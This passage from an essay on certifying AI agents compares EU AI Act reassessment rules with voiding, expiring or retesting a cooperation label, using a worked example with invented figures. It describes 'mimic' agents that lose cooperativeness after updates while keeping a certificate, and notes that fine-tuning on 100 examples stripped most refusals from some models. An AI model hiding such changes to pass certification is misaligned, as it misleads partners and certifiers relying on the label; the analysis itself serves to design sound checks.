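Costly signalling is one explanation, since people who planned to stay had more reason to accept the sacrifices. But the study has no data on which people joined or how much they worked. Strict rules could also have kept members in by cutting them off from other places to live. Strong shared belief could have produced both the rules and the cooperation. Communes that lasted longer may also have had more time to add rules and leave records of them.

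Sacrifice did not help the secular communes, which suggests that it isn't enough on its own to keep out free riders. The religious communes Sosis and Bressler studied also made demands that members had to meet in person every day, whereas the owner of an AI agent can pay a fee once and replace the agent the next day.

### EU rules on modified systems

Like older product law, the EU's AI Act sets rules for when a changed product needs a new approval. Before selling a high-risk AI system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, a provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a later change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

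The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be reassessed after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider described and assessed in advance don't count. For example, a provider could specify how a system will keep learning and test the effects within set limits. If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system, that company takes on the provider's duties. Where an outside body carries out the assessment, its certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the body can extend it after a reassessment.

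The rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and include the language models behind most agents, use a different trigger. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies such a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

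Few fine-tuned models would reach that level. Training a model takes roughly the same computation per token each time, so a model first trained on 15 trillion tokens would need further training on about 5 trillion to reach it. Guo and colleagues removed most refusals from some models by training them on just 100 harmless examples. The compute threshold may be a sensible way to decide who has to write documentation, but it would be a poor test of whether a cooperation label is still valid.

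The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under the original Act, the rules for most high-risk systems were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the two high-risk dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, so they may have changed in the Act's latest consolidated text.

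Most purchasing agents would probably not count as high-risk, so the rules on substantial modification wouldn't cover them. Those rules are still a useful template for a private certifier, especially the idea of approving some changes in advance.

### Void, expire or retest

A certifier could void a model's label after any change, let the successor inherit it until a fixed expiry date, or let the successor inherit it after passing a retest. No study appears to have compared these three rules for AI agents, so the example below uses invented figures.

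Suppose an owner updates an agent every month, and each update has a 10 percent chance of turning a cooperator into a mimic. A full test costs $2,000 and is always accurate. A shorter retest costs $200 and detects 80 percent of mimics. When a version fails either test, the owner goes back to the version that passed the first full test. The last column gives the average payoff to a cooperative partner in the donation game, where the partner gains 2 from a cooperator and loses 1 to a mimic.

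| Rule | Cost of tests per year | Cost per deal (1,000 deals a year) | Cost per deal (1 million deals a year) | Share of the year with a cooperative version | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Void on any change | $24,000 | $24 | 2.4 cents | 100% | 2.0 |
| Inherit for one year | $2,000 | $2 | 0.2 cents | 60% | 0.8 |
| Inherit after retesting | $4,200 | $4.20 | 0.42 cents | 98% | 1.9 |

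Voiding the label protects partners best and puts the whole cost on the owner. It is also simple to enforce where platforms can use hardware attestation. Small developers do worst under this rule. If the label is worth $5 per deal, an owner with 1,000 deals can't afford it, while for an owner with a million deals it is a minor expense.

The small developer could update less often, but might then put off fixing security flaws. It could also rent a large company's certified model and leave it unchanged, but that would strengthen the companies that already dominate the market, and the label would still lapse whenever the large company updated the model.

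An expiry date is the cheapest rule for owners of all sizes, but it shifts the losses to their partners. By the last month of the year, only 31 percent of agents that started as cooperators would still be running a cooperative version. A dishonest owner could pass the test and change the model the next day while keeping the certificate until it expired. Honest owners would eventually lose out too, because partners would learn to trust the certificate less.

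An expiry date also doesn't depend on how often a model changes. If a label lasted four years, like some certificates under the AI Act, an agent with monthly updates would have less than a 1 percent chance of still being cooperative when the label expired. A limit on the number of updates would work better, though owners could then bundle several changes into one update.

In this example, retesting costs the small developer far less than voiding does and protects partners almost as well. But if a retest cost as much as a full test, the two rules would cost the same, and if retests missed most mimics, the result would be closer to that of expiry. Someone also has to pay to develop the shorter test and keep its questions secret, and the certifier would probably pass that cost on to all its customers.

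Lower fees could help small developers. Under the AI Act, fees for conformity assessment should take account of a small provider's size. But a mimic's owner could exploit a discount on a cooperation label by splitting a business into several small companies and submitting a model through each. The certifier could limit this by checking who controls the applicants and discounting only the first attempt.

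Any of these rules would require fewer retests if it borrowed the AI Act's idea of planned changes. Filling in the blanks for products, budgets and deadlines in a certified prompt is one such change. The certifier could also test a lower-precision copy alongside the original. It should be more careful about approving a fine-tuning method in advance, because Vo and colleagues' eight teacher models, all trained in the same way, produced very different data for their students.

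The certifier also has to decide what happens while a successor waits for its retest. Suspending the label protects partners, but a small developer with only one agent could lose its income in the meantime, while a larger one could keep its old version running. Under a temporary label, the successor could make only small deals, each backed by a stake. The owner could keep trading, and partners would know that the certifier had not yet tested the new version.
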